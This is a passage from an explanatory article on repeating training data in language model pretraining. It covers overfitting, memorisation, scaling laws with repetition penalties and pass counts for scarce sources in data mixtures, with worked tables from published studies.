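# Repeating High-Quality Data in Language Model Pretraining: Overfitting, Memorisation and the Choice of Epoch Caps

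## What does it mean to repeat data in pretraining, and how is the effect measured?

Pretraining is the first and longest stage in building a large language model. Developers train the model on a large body of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and it learns to predict each token from the ones before it. After every batch, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numerical weights that produce its predictions, to make the actual next tokens slightly more probable. OpenAI's GPT-3, described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two coding models that each trained on more than 30 trillion tokens, over 100 times as many as GPT-3.

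Repetition means that the model trains on some text more than once. One full pass over a set of text is an epoch. Below, U is the number of unique tokens in a source or corpus, D is the token budget (everything the model trains on, including repeats), and R is the total number of passes. Some papers count only the extra passes, R − 1, so their figures are one lower.

The usual yardstick is held-out loss. Developers keep some text out of training and compute the model's average prediction error on it:

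L = −(1/M) × Σ log p(token | preceding tokens)

Here M is the number of held-out tokens and p is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. A lower loss is better. A model that assigned every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of log 8, or about 2.08. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the loss (8 in this example), or bits per byte, which can be compared across models with different tokenisers.

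### Why good text runs short

Raw web text is plentiful, but developers discard most of it. The developers of *Olmo 3* (2025), an openly documented model family, started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Filtering by criteria such as spam, length and language cut these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, under 4% of the original. These still contained about 8 trillion tokens. FineMath, a collection of the best mathematical web pages, has 34.1 billion tokens, roughly 240 times fewer. Smaller languages have even less text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) puts the filtered web text available in Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian at around 100 million tokens.

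Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* that the share of specialised text shrinks as training budgets grow, because general web text can grow with the budget and specialised text mostly cannot. Used once, FineMath would make up 3.4% of a one-trillion-token run but only 0.1% of a 30-trillion-token run. Repeating specialised text keeps its share up, which matters because, in earlier work that Li and colleagues cite, models could fail to learn the contents of a knowledge-dense source whose share fell below a critical threshold.

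### Counting the passes

Developers describe their training data as a blend: a list of sources, each with a share of the token budget. The share, the budget and the size of the source together fix how often the model passes over it:

passes over a source = share × D / U

If a developer has 50 billion unique tokens of mathematics, gives them 5% of the blend and trains for 2 trillion tokens, the run draws 100 billion mathematics tokens, which is two passes. Doubling the training budget to 4 trillion tokens without changing the blend raises this to 200 billion tokens, or four passes, even though the developer never chose to repeat the mathematics more. To stay at two passes, the developer would have to halve the share to 2.5%.

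The published blend of *Olmo 3* shows the range that a single run can contain. The last column applies the formula.

| Source | Unique tokens in the pool | Share of the blend | Tokens in the run | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (Common Crawl) | 8.14 trillion | 76.1% | 4.51 trillion | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 13.6% | 805 billion | 0.83 |
| Code (Stack-Edu) | 137 billion | 6.89% | 409 billion | 3.0 |
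| Mathematical web pages (FineMath) | 34.1 billion | 2.56% | 152 billion | 4.5 |
| arXiv papers | 21.4 billion | 0.86% | 50.8 billion | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 0.04% | 2.51 billion | 0.68 |

A value below one means that the run used only part of the source. Because these counts are averages, they can hide repetition. The developers dropped the web pages with the lowest quality scores but included some of the highest-scoring ones several times, even though the average was 0.55. They also describe the full 5.93-trillion-token run as one epoch, which can mislead because they mean one pass over the finished blend, and that blend already contained FineMath four and a half times.

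For some years, the standard advice was not to repeat data. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) argued that developers should enlarge the dataset and train for a single pass, because overfitting does not occur in one-epoch training. *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes* (Aitchison, 2024) later explained that ordinary training optimises the same quantity as the test loss as long as every training example is new. GPT-3's developers had enough web text to avoid any repeats, but chose to sample the sources they thought better more often. They made 3.4 passes over Wikipedia and 2.9 over WebText2 (pages that people had linked to), but only 0.44 over Common Crawl. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* describes this choice as accepting "a small amount of overfitting" in return for quality. According to Muennighoff and colleagues, most large models still trained for about one epoch until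 2023, when their own experiments suggested that a few passes do little harm. Repetition has since become routine. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which presents a collection of openly licensed text, set its smaller sources to repeat six times in a trillion-token run, and *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) trained two models for four epochs on a whole corpus of 570 billion high-quality tokens.

### The Chinchilla law

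Most work on repetition starts from a formula for training without it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted the final loss as a function of the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

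E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added when a model is too small to represent every pattern in the text, and it shrinks as N grows. The third is the loss added by too little training, and it shrinks as D grows. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the last two terms are about 0.08 and 0.16, so the predicted loss is about 1.94.

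Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, so at a fixed compute budget a larger model must train on fewer tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best balance raises N and D about equally, which leads to the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla was trained at exactly this ratio, while GPT-3 had fewer than two tokens per parameter. The rule is approximate, since the fitted formula by itself implies about 60 tokens per parameter for a model of Chinchilla's size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also stresses that 20 is optimal only for minimising loss at a fixed training budget. Developers who expect heavy use prefer to train a smaller model on many more tokens, because it is cheaper to run. The 7-billion-parameter version of *Olmo 3* had about 850 tokens per parameter and the 32-billion version about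 170. Such high ratios increase the demand for text, and therefore the pressure to repeat data.

In the law, D counts training tokens, and no term distinguishes new tokens from repeated ones. Hoffmann and colleagues state that they work in the "infinite data regime", where a run uses fewer tokens than the corpus holds. (Chinchilla did make 3.4 passes over Wikipedia, but Wikipedia was only 1% of the blend.) If Chinchilla had trained on 2.8 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion, the law's third term would fall from 0.163 to 0.134, whether the second 1.4 trillion tokens were new or a repeat of the first. The law would still predict improvement at the fiftieth pass. Several groups have since added terms for repetition, including Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*.

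The law is also an imperfect predictor of the loss of models trained on fresh data. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested it on the original runs, which the replication attempt *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) had partially reconstructed. The law described those runs well as a set, but when fitted to small runs, it predicted larger ones less accurately as the gap in compute widened. If a study estimates the harm of repetition by subtracting the law's prediction from a measured loss, its estimate includes this error, so it is safer to train a model on fresh data and measure its loss.

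### Two settings

Some experiments repeat an entire corpus, so the model trains on every document R times and D = R × U. Muennighoff and colleagues did this, reshuffling the text after each pass. Other experiments repeat one source and use only new text from the rest. For example, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, mixed as few as 50 million tokens of German with enough English web text that none of the English had to be repeated.

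The same epoch count describes very different runs in the two settings. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, give the bookkeeping. If a fraction f of the training tokens comes from a subset that the model passes over R times, and everything else is fresh, the number of unique tokens in the run is

U = D × (1 − f + f/R)

When f is 10% and the model makes ten passes over the repeated source, U is 91% of D, whereas ten passes over a whole corpus leave U at 10% of D. Sedova and colleagues call the mixed case a "structurally different regime" and object to the common practice of applying a limit measured on whole-corpus repetition to a single source in a blend.

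Most commercial runs belong to the mixed setting, where the average number of passes over the whole corpus is a poor measure of repetition. Poolside drew its 30 trillion training tokens from about 27 trillion unique ones, an average of about 1.1 passes. Its developers still found excessive repetition in the most valuable subsets of the first model's data, and they changed the data for the second model.

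### Two comparisons

Whether repeating data helps depends on what it is compared with. Chai and Xiong distinguish two baselines, both for a model of the same size. One is a single pass over the same unique tokens, which is the right comparison for a developer who has no more text and must decide whether to keep training. The other is a single pass over D fresh tokens, at equal compute, which shows how much the developer loses by not having new text. The excess loss is the held-out loss of the repeated run minus that of the fresh run.

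Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model reaches a loss of 2.600 after one pass over 100 billion tokens and 2.495 after four passes, and that training on 400 billion fresh tokens would have brought it to 2.490. Repetition lowers the loss by 0.105 compared with stopping after one pass, but leaves it 0.005 higher than training on fresh data would. Chai and Xiong also convert the gain into fresh tokens. If the four-pass run matches a single pass over 370 billion fresh tokens, then the 300 billion repeated tokens lowered the loss as much as 270 billion more fresh tokens would have, so each was worth 0.9 of a fresh token.

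Published claims do not always include both baselines. The Galactica models, an early exception to single-pass training, trained for 4.25 epochs with validation loss falling throughout, which showed that continued training was worthwhile. Muennighoff and colleagues noted that, without a fresh-data run, nobody could tell how much worse the repeated data was than new data. In their own largest comparison, which included such a run, an 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained for one epoch on 178 billion.

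Mixtures complicate the second baseline because repeats replace new text of a different kind. Li and colleagues fix the total token budget, so every extra pass over the specialised source leaves less room for fresh web text. If the source's unique tokens equal 5% of the budget, one pass leaves 95% for the web and five passes leave 75%. The best number of passes therefore depends on how much the model would have learned from the web text. It also depends on which held-out text the experimenter uses. Li and colleagues measure loss on both the specialised domain and general pretraining text, since a mixture can lower one loss while raising the other.

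### Three different outcomes

Papers on repetition report three kinds of harm. One is overfitting, in which further training on repeated text raises held-out loss. In the German experiments of Sedova and colleagues, loss on unseen German first fell and then rose steeply when the German share was high. Overfitting is a stricter condition than excess loss, because a run can have a higher loss than a matching run on fresh data and still improve with every pass. In that case, the repeated text still helps, but less than new text would.

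Memorisation is the model's ability to reproduce particular passages from its training data. A typical test is to give the model the opening of a training document and check whether it continues the text word for word. Held-out loss is measured on text outside the training data, so the two measures can't substitute for each other. Chai and Xiong measure only held-out loss and treat extracting training text as a separate subject.

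The third outcome is a fall in benchmark scores, which measure performance on tests of knowledge, reasoning or coding. Across large differences in scale, these scores follow loss quite well. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports consistent gains across a broad range of tasks as loss fell. Loss is a less reliable guide when the differences are smaller. Lovelace and colleagues compared a 700-million-parameter model trained for ten epochs on 500 million tokens with a 950-million-parameter model trained for seven, at equal compute. The larger model had better perplexity (19.34 against 20.44) but a slightly worse average over 19 benchmark tasks (1.40 bits per byte against 1.38, where lower is better). The same reversal appeared at half the compute. These benchmark gaps are small enough to be noise, but *Adapting Qwen3 to Tajik from 0.6B to 8B* (2026) provides a clearer example. It gave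 existing models further training in Tajik and found that lower loss on text did not bring better understanding of the language.

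## How does held-out loss change when a whole corpus is repeated?

Muennighoff and colleagues are the source of the rule of thumb that a model can train on its data for about four epochs with almost no harm. In 2023 they trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on subsets of C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. The longest runs used 900 billion tokens, and the most repetitive ran for 1,500 epochs. Each smaller subset was contained in the larger ones, so a difference in loss could not come from a luckier choice of documents. The learning rate, which sets how far each batch moves the parameters, fell tenfold over the planned length of each run. The researchers never stopped a run early, because they wanted to see how bad overfitting could get.

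### Results at 4, 16 and 40 epochs

In the comparison behind the rule, Muennighoff and colleagues trained models of three sizes on about 20 tokens per parameter. They held compute fixed for each size and varied how many of the tokens were unique. The 2.8-billion-parameter model, for example, always trained on 55 billion tokens, which could be 55 billion unique tokens seen once, 14 billion seen four times or 1.25 billion seen 44 times. The other two models had 4.2 billion parameters with 84 billion training tokens, and 8.7 billion parameters with 178 billion.

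The final loss hardly changed with up to four epochs, then rose steadily at 5, 7 and 14 epochs. The 0.5% gap for the largest model comes from these runs. With 44 epochs, the loss fell at first, began rising partway through training and finished far above the others. The same runs on OSCAR, a noisier web corpus, showed the same pattern.

Benchmark scores followed a similar pattern. The table shows average scores for the 2.8-billion-parameter models across 19 tasks and five random seeds, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

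| Epochs | Unique tokens | Average score, C4 | Average score, OSCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 billion | 20.9 | 19.4 |
| 2 | 28 billion | 20.4 | 18.5 |
| 4 | 14 billion | 20.6 | 18.2 |
| 7 | 9 billion | 19.7 | 18.1 |
| 14 | 4 billion | 19.2 | 16.8 |
| 44 | 1.25 billion | 14.1 | 12.7 |

Muennighoff and colleagues report no significant differences up to four epochs. The C4 results support this clearly enough, but on OSCAR the average score fell by 0.9 points with the first repeat. The standard errors were 0.2 to 0.5, so that repeat may have slightly lowered performance.

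Galactica's developers stopped training when validation loss rose slightly at the start of the fifth epoch. Muennighoff and colleagues saw similar jumps in their 8.7-billion-parameter runs, often just as a new epoch began, but the loss soon started falling again. They suspect that Galactica's developers stopped too soon.

The figures of 16 and 40 epochs come mainly from a curve fitted to the runs. In the journal version of their paper, Muennighoff and colleagues plot the loss of a 4.2-billion-parameter model with 12 billion unique tokens. They label the region up to four epochs "almost as good as new data". Further along the plot, they write "At 40 epochs, repeating is worthless".

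### What a repeated token is worth

The curve rests on a simple assumption. A model has already learned part of what a text can teach, so each repeat is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. If that fraction is d, the second pass is worth 1 − d of a fresh one, the third (1 − d)², and so on. Muennighoff and colleagues add up this series and approximate the sum by

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/R*))

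Here D′ is the effective data, meaning the number of fresh tokens that would have lowered the loss as much. R* equals (1 − d)/d and sets how quickly repeats lose their value. D′ then takes the place of D in the Chinchilla law. A fit to 182 runs gave R* = 15.387756, which means that each repeat is worth about 6% less than the last. With that constant, the formula gives these values:

| Passes (R) | Worth in fresh passes (D′/U) | Average worth of a repeated token | Worth of the last pass |
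|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.73 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 10.6 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| 40 | 15.2 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| No limit | 16.4 | falls to 0 | falls to 0 |

With 12 billion unique tokens, four passes process 48 billion tokens and are worth about 45 billion fresh ones. Forty passes process 480 billion tokens and are worth 182 billion fresh ones. No number of passes can be worth more than 197 billion fresh tokens.

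Muennighoff and colleagues put the end of meaningful gains at sixteen epochs, where the number of extra passes, 15, roughly equals R*. The curve does not bend sharply there, however, and the sixteenth pass still counts for 39% of a fresh one. At 40 epochs, where they describe repetition as "worthless", a pass counts for 8% of a fresh one.

Repetition affects loss much less than it affects the effective token count, because loss responds weakly to data at this scale. For the 8.7-billion-parameter model, replacing 178 billion fresh tokens with four passes over a smaller corpus reduces effective data by 7%, which raises the data term of the scaling law only from 0.160 to 0.164.

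The full law also discounts parameters. If a model is larger than the Chinchilla-optimal size for its unique tokens, the excess parameters count for progressively less, with a constant of 5.3 instead of 15.4. Together the two discounts predict a gap of about 0.7% for the four-epoch run, compared with the measured 0.5%. The parameter discount accounts for nearly three quarters of the predicted gap.

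### Losses that rise

The formula cannot describe overfitting. Every further pass increases D′, and a larger D′ always lowers the predicted loss, so the prediction keeps falling towards the loss that 16.4 × U fresh tokens would give. Since D′ is never smaller than U, the formula also never predicts a higher loss for a repeated run than for a single pass over the same text. The discount on parameters does not change this, because it depends on the model's size and the number of unique tokens, not on the number of passes.

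Measured loss can rise with enough repetition. With 100 million unique tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues found the lowest loss at 59 epochs. In a set of smaller models trained on the same amount of text, loss was higher at 200 epochs and then fell again in longer runs, a pattern known as double descent. They removed most such runs before fitting because their formula assumes loss never worsens.

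They accepted this because they expected better regularisation (techniques that discourage a model from fitting its training data too closely) to turn the rise into a plateau. They also thought a forecast of the rise would have little practical use, since a developer can stop training. They tried an alternative formula that allowed loss to rise by shrinking the law's exponents with repetition. They fitted it to 296 runs, including the ones they had removed, but dropped it because it made the returns from repetition diminish far too slowly.

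The argument about stopping is weaker than it looks because developers usually fix the learning-rate schedule before a run begins, so they need to know the right number of epochs in advance. They cannot predict from a curve that only flattens when held-out loss will start to rise.

Other groups have also documented the turn. *To Repeat or Not To Repeat* (2023), which appeared in the same month as the four-epoch result, called it "multi-epoch degradation". Its experiments trained T5, an older type of model that learns to fill in missing spans of text, on subsets of C4 repeated 64 and 256 times. Larger models overfitted more, but performance did not degrade when a larger dataset was repeated the same number of times. These repeat counts are far higher than four, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

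Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained models on 10 to 100 million unique tokens of FineWeb, a more recent filtered web corpus. At a fixed model size, held-out loss reached its minimum after roughly 9 to 14 epochs and then rose, while training loss kept falling. Held-out loss rose less when they averaged the predictions of several independently trained models, so some of the late increase comes from errors that differ between models. In their mathematical analysis of a simplified model with as many parameters as training examples, only these errors keep growing, while the error shared by all the models stays bounded.

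Chai and Xiong compared repeated runs with single-pass runs on the same number of unique tokens, and about a quarter of the repeated runs in these comparisons finished with a higher loss. No effective-data formula can reproduce that result. Across 175 runs, an effective-data law had a root-mean-square error of 13%, compared with 3% for a law with a separate penalty for repetition.

### A separate penalty for repetition

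Lovelace and colleagues developed such a law by training models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on FineWeb, with 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens and up to 16 epochs. They repeated data only in runs with 25 million to 500 million parameters and at most 800 million unique tokens.

Their method separates the harm of repetition from the ordinary effects of model size and training length. They first fitted the Chinchilla law to 60 single-epoch runs, where it explained 99.8% of the variation in loss. Keeping those constants fixed, they then predicted the loss of every repeated run as if all of its tokens were new, with D = U × R. The residual, which is the observed loss minus this prediction, estimates how much repetition raised the loss. It followed a power law in the number of extra passes, and the power law was steeper for larger models and for smaller corpora.

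The simplest version of their law adds one term with one new constant, P:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × R)^β + P × (R − 1) × N/U

In the data term, a repeated token counts as much as a new one, and the last term adds a penalty for the overfitting that repetition causes. With a single epoch, the last term is zero and the formula reduces to the Chinchilla law. On FineWeb, P was 0.023, so each extra pass raises loss by 0.023 for a model with as many parameters as unique tokens, and by about 0.001 for a model with 20 unique tokens per parameter.

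The most flexible version has four constants, and its penalty is

P × (R − 1)^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ

The fit gave δ = 1.68, κ = 1.35 and γ = 0.64, with a correspondingly tiny P. Because δ is above 1, the damage grows faster than linearly, so five times as many extra passes do about 15 times as much damage. The worked example applies the published constants to a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens. The last column uses the effective-data formula, refitted to the same experiments (R* = 7.75).

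| Passes | Data term | Penalty | Loss, penalty law | Loss, effective-data law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.005 | 3.55 | 3.55 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 3.30 | 3.32 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 3.21 | 3.17 |
| 12 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 3.27 | 3.11 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 3.41 | 3.08 |

The two laws predict nearly the same loss up to four passes. Beyond eight, the penalty law predicts that loss rises with more passes, while the other law predicts that it keeps falling. Loss rises under the penalty law because each further doubling of the passes removes less from the data term and adds more to the penalty. Even with less than one unique token per parameter, as in this example, the four passes allowed by the four-epoch rule raise loss by only 1% compared with fresh data, whereas eight raise it by over 4%.

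Lovelace and colleagues compared the laws on their own experiments, a rerun of those experiments on FineWeb-Edu (a subset of FineWeb selected for educational quality), and the public results from the 2023 study. The table shows what share of the variation in loss among repeated runs each law explains.

| Law | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu | 2023 runs on C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective data | 58% | 63% | 84% |
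| Effective data and parameters | 58% | 63% | 87% |
| Penalty with one constant | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Penalty with four constants | 99% | 99% | 96% |

The one-constant penalty has no more fitted constants than the effective-data formula, so extra constants do not explain its advantage. However, the comparison on the 2023 runs is somewhat harsh on the effective-data formula, because Lovelace and colleagues included runs of up to 64 epochs and filtered them more leniently than Muennighoff and colleagues had. Part of the formula's error therefore comes from cases that its designers had deliberately excluded.

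The rerun on FineWeb-Edu barely changed the result, with P moving by 5% to 0.022 and an exponent on extra passes of 1.72. On the 2023 runs, P was 0.0029, an eighth of its value on FineWeb, and the exponent was 1.04, so damage grew almost in proportion to the extra passes. Chai and Xiong subtracted the losses of real fresh-data runs instead of those predicted by a scaling law, and obtained an exponent of 1.07 on the combined ratio (R − 1) × N/U. Several sets of experiments thus support the need for a penalty, but only Lovelace and colleagues' own clearly show damage accelerating steeply with extra passes.

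For a model with 146 million parameters and 100 million unique tokens, the four-constant law fitted on FineWeb predicts the lowest loss at about ten epochs. In the 2023 runs of exactly that size, loss was lowest at 59 epochs. The studies used different corpora, tokenisers, architectures and training settings, and no experiment has established which of these differences explains the gap. Weight decay, a form of regularisation, is a plausible candidate, since Lovelace and colleagues reduced P by about 70% by strengthening it.

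Extrapolation to larger runs is also uncertain. For the four-epoch run of the 8.7-billion-parameter model, the one-constant penalty predicts an excess loss of 0.014, and the measured gap is about 0.012 (0.5%). The four-constant version fits the small runs better but predicts 0.038, about three times the measured gap. Lovelace and colleagues caution that they cannot confirm their exponents at the scale of frontier models and that their law does not capture double descent.

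### Refitting the 2023 law

The effective-data law builds on the Chinchilla constants for single-pass training. Hoffmann and colleagues had not published these constants for C4, so Muennighoff and colleagues derived them from 54 data points in Hoffmann and colleagues' C4 experiments. For one large compute budget, the derived constants gave an optimal model size close to the one Hoffmann and colleagues recommended (70 billion parameters against 73 billion).

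Lovelace and colleagues checked the base law, with its borrowed constants, against the 2023 runs. Twenty-nine of those runs lasted a single epoch, so they involved no repetition and a sound base law should describe them closely. The borrowed constants explained 71% of the variation among these runs, while constants refitted to them explained 99%. The researchers who first fitted the constants and those who trained the 2023 runs had both used C4, but differences in tokenisation, preprocessing and training code were apparently enough to stop the constants from transferring.

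The correction for repetition looked more powerful than it was because the base fitted poorly. With the borrowed constants, adding the discounts on data and parameters raised the explained variation over all runs from 45% to 79%. With the refitted constants, it rose from 86% to 93%. The discount on parameters nearly disappeared, as its constant went from 5.3 to about 3,300, where excess parameters lose almost no value. Lovelace and colleagues conclude that this discount had mostly compensated for errors in the base. Removing it reverses the 2023 advice to put extra compute into epochs faster than into model size.

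This affects R*, and therefore the 16-epoch figure, but not the 0.5% gap at four epochs, which compares the measured losses of two models and uses no base law. On the 2023 runs with a refitted base law, the data-only formula gives R* = 23.8. The published value is 15.4, and the value on FineWeb is 7.8. Across that range, four passes over a corpus are equivalent to 3.5 to 3.8 passes' worth of fresh data, while sixteen are equivalent to about 7.6 to 12. The value of the first few repeats is therefore much better established than the point at which further repeats stop helping.

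### What "four epochs" covers

The four-pass rule compares repeated text with fresh text at equal compute. The value of each pass declines gradually, with no sharp drop after the fourth. By the 2023 formula, the fourth pass is worth 85% of a pass over fresh text, and the fifth is worth 80%. A developer who accepts a slightly larger gap in held-out loss would set the limit higher.

The four-epoch rule does not determine when a developer with no more text should stop. In experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues with 100 million unique tokens, the Chinchilla-optimal model reached a loss of 8.10 after a single epoch. The best model, about 20 times larger and trained for 59 epochs, reached 3.72. This improvement took over a thousand times as much compute, which could have trained a far better model if more text had existed. With the text fixed, however, stopping at four epochs would have forgone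 much of the possible reduction in loss.

The conditions of the original runs also limit where the rule applies. All of the fixed-compute comparisons used about 20 training tokens per parameter, far fewer than many current models receive, and repeated a general web corpus in full. Chai and Xiong varied the training budget from 5 to 300 tokens per parameter. The second epoch was nearly as good as fresh data at every budget (each of its tokens was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens), but the value of later epochs depended on the budget.

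Theory gives reason to doubt that any single number could hold everywhere. In the 2023 formula, four passes are worth the same 3.73 whether the corpus has a million tokens or a trillion. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* analyses the same quantity in linear regression, a much simpler problem that permits exact results. It defines the effective reuse rate as the factor by which a dataset would have to grow for a single pass to match K passes over the original. In strongly convex problems, the better-behaved of the two settings, this rate grows in proportion to the logarithm of the dataset's size until it reaches K, where a repeat is worth as much as new data. The number of passes worth nearly as much as new data therefore rises slowly with the size of the corpus, doubling when the number of examples is squared.

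## What changes when only one source in a mixture is repeated?

The four-epoch rule comes from runs that repeated all of their text. A single scarce source can be repeated many more times if the rest of the mixture is new. Sedova and colleagues found the lowest loss on the scarce source's own domain at up to 15 to 20 passes. This doesn't necessarily conflict with other experiments in which repeating a tenth of the training text about a hundred times or more raised loss on general text by as much as wasting a third of the compute would have, because those experiments used far more passes and measured a different loss.

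### How far a scarce source can stretch

Sedova and colleagues did more than 2,000 training runs with models of 101 million to 805 million parameters. In the main experiments, they cut German web text to between 50 million and 1 billion tokens and mixed it with English web text, which never ran out. They did the same with French, Swahili and mathematical web pages, and also combined two scarce sources, Wikipedia and scientific papers. Each training example came from the scarce source with probability h, that source's share of the mixture. The number of passes over it was therefore r = h × D / U, where U counts only the scarce source's unique tokens. For each model size and German set, they tried 19 to 27 values of h and tracked the loss on unseen German text.

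This loss started to rise during training only when the German share was high and the set was small. For each token budget, one share gave the lowest loss, and the number of passes over the set at that share grew with the budget.

Different blends can lead to the same number of passes over the 50-million-token set, as its published shares show. Each model trained on about 100 tokens per parameter.

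| Model | Token budget | Best German share | German tokens in the run | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 million parameters | 10.1 billion | 9.5% | 0.96 billion | 19 |
| 539 million parameters | 53.9 billion | 1.9% | 1.02 billion | 20 |

The best shares differ fivefold, but both amount to about 20 passes. A developer who used the 9.5% share for the larger model would make 102 passes. The larger model's best setting was the highest that Sedova and colleagues tested for this set, about 20 passes, so the true optimum may be higher.

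The optimum can also exceed twenty passes. A 101-million-parameter model trained for 30 billion tokens did best with around 30 passes when its mixture included 20 million tokens of Wikipedia and 100 million of scientific papers. With 25 times as much of both sources, the optimum stayed below seven, though the largest share tested, 60%, allowed only six. The exact number matters little, because across a wide range of pass counts the loss was no worse than the best loss achievable with 10% less compute.

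The mixture is worthwhile only when German data is scarce. When Sedova and colleagues supplied about 60 billion German tokens, enough to avoid any repetition, a higher German share always gave a lower German loss.

### Is the number of passes all that matters?

Sedova and colleagues write that the onset of overfitting is "governed by the repetition factor r alone". This explains why a mixture share that is safe with 500 million German tokens can be harmful with 50 million, which are repeated ten times as often at the same share.

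Their own results across model sizes contradict the claim. With 100 million German tokens making up 20% of the mixture, every model had made the same number of passes at any given point in training, yet the larger models eventually overfitted while the smallest levelled off or kept improving. The larger models still reached lower losses before their losses began to rise. The best number of passes was also lower for larger models at a given token budget, and it rose with the budget.

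The best number of passes also depends on the kind of text. Li and colleagues, who likewise mixed one specialised source with fresh web text, found the lowest loss at around five passes for mathematics and at fewer for code, Wikipedia and medical text. Each source's unique tokens made up 2.5% to 10% of the token budget, compared with 0.1% to 0.5% for the smallest German set, so five passes filled between an eighth and a half of the run.

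The learning rate schedule may also affect the comparison. Sedova and colleagues kept the rate constant after a short warm-up, which let them measure the loss at many pass counts in a single run. Developers usually lower the rate towards the end of training, and Chai and Xiong found that this can change which mixture looks better. As the rate fell, the penalty for eight passes over a whole corpus grew from 0.113 to 0.169 bits per byte. The penalty for drawing half the tokens from a subset repeated 32 times stayed near 0.14, so the whole-corpus penalty became the larger of the two in the last tenth of training. The figure of 15 to 20 passes therefore needs checking with a learning rate that falls towards the end.

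### The mixture law

To predict the best share, Sedova and colleagues applied the 2023 effective-data formula to the scarce source alone, with a newly fitted constant, r₁, in place of R*. The result, D_T, is the scarce source's worth in fresh target tokens. The generic text is all new, so it counts in full. A German token teaches more about German than an English one does, and the law expresses this with a weight, τ:

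D_eff = (1 − h) × D + τ × D_T

For a model of fixed size, the predicted loss on the target domain is

L = E + A/D_eff^α + γ × h

The last term is a cost proportional to the target share. A longer version adds terms for model size.

If the scarce source fills the whole run, h is 1 and the first term of D_eff disappears. Effective data then cannot exceed τ × (1 + r₁) × U, however long training lasts. In a mixture, fresh text makes the first term grow with every batch, so the model can keep improving even after further passes over the scarce source add nothing.

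It also gives a simple account of where the optimum comes from. Raising the share slightly replaces a fresh generic token, worth 1, with a repeated target token, worth τ × e^(−(r − 1)/r₁). Effective data is greatest when the two are equal, which happens at

r = 1 + r₁ × ln τ

Suppose, with invented numbers, that r₁ is 7 and a new target token is worth ten generic ones. Effective data then peaks at 17 passes. If a new target token is worth only two generic ones, it peaks at six. When γ is positive, the penalty term γ × h lowers the best share.

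Like the formula it builds on, the law cannot reproduce the runs in which German loss began to rise, but it can still rank different shares at the same budget.

Sedova and colleagues fitted the law to the first half of training and tested it on the second half. The table shows weighted R², which gives more weight to runs with heavy repetition. A value of 1 means a perfect prediction, and a negative value means a prediction worse than always guessing the average.

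| Law | German | Mathematics | Wikipedia and papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture law | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Repeats counted as new text | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Whole corpus treated as one source | −40.7 | −0.49 | −1.16 |

The last row is a strong argument against using a whole-corpus formula for a mixture.

Choosing a share is a harder test of the mixture law than predicting a loss. In the median case, following the law's recommendation would have wasted 26% of the training tokens, because the best share reached the same loss with 26% fewer. Ignoring repetition would have wasted 88%. When the researchers fitted the law to smaller models and used it to choose a share for the largest, the waste was 24% for mathematics and 58% for German. For French and Swahili it was at least 94%, because the recommended shares fell outside the range they had tested. The law is therefore more reliable for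 extending a run at a known model size than for planning a run at a new one.

The two-source law did transfer to a mixture with two scarce sources. Sedova and colleagues used it to set each source's share separately, which gave 35 passes over Wikipedia and 17 over the scientific papers. This mixture had a lower average loss than the best one they found by keeping the two shares proportional to the sources' sizes and searching over their combined share.

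### More than extra quantity

In the mixture law, fresh text helps only by adding to the effective data. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that its timing also matters. They trained models with 150 million parameters for 4 billion tokens, with only 4 million unique tokens from a target domain. They trained the baseline on web text first, then on the target text alone for a tuned number of passes. In the other runs, they moved some of the web text from the first stage into the second, keeping the total amount of each kind of text the same.

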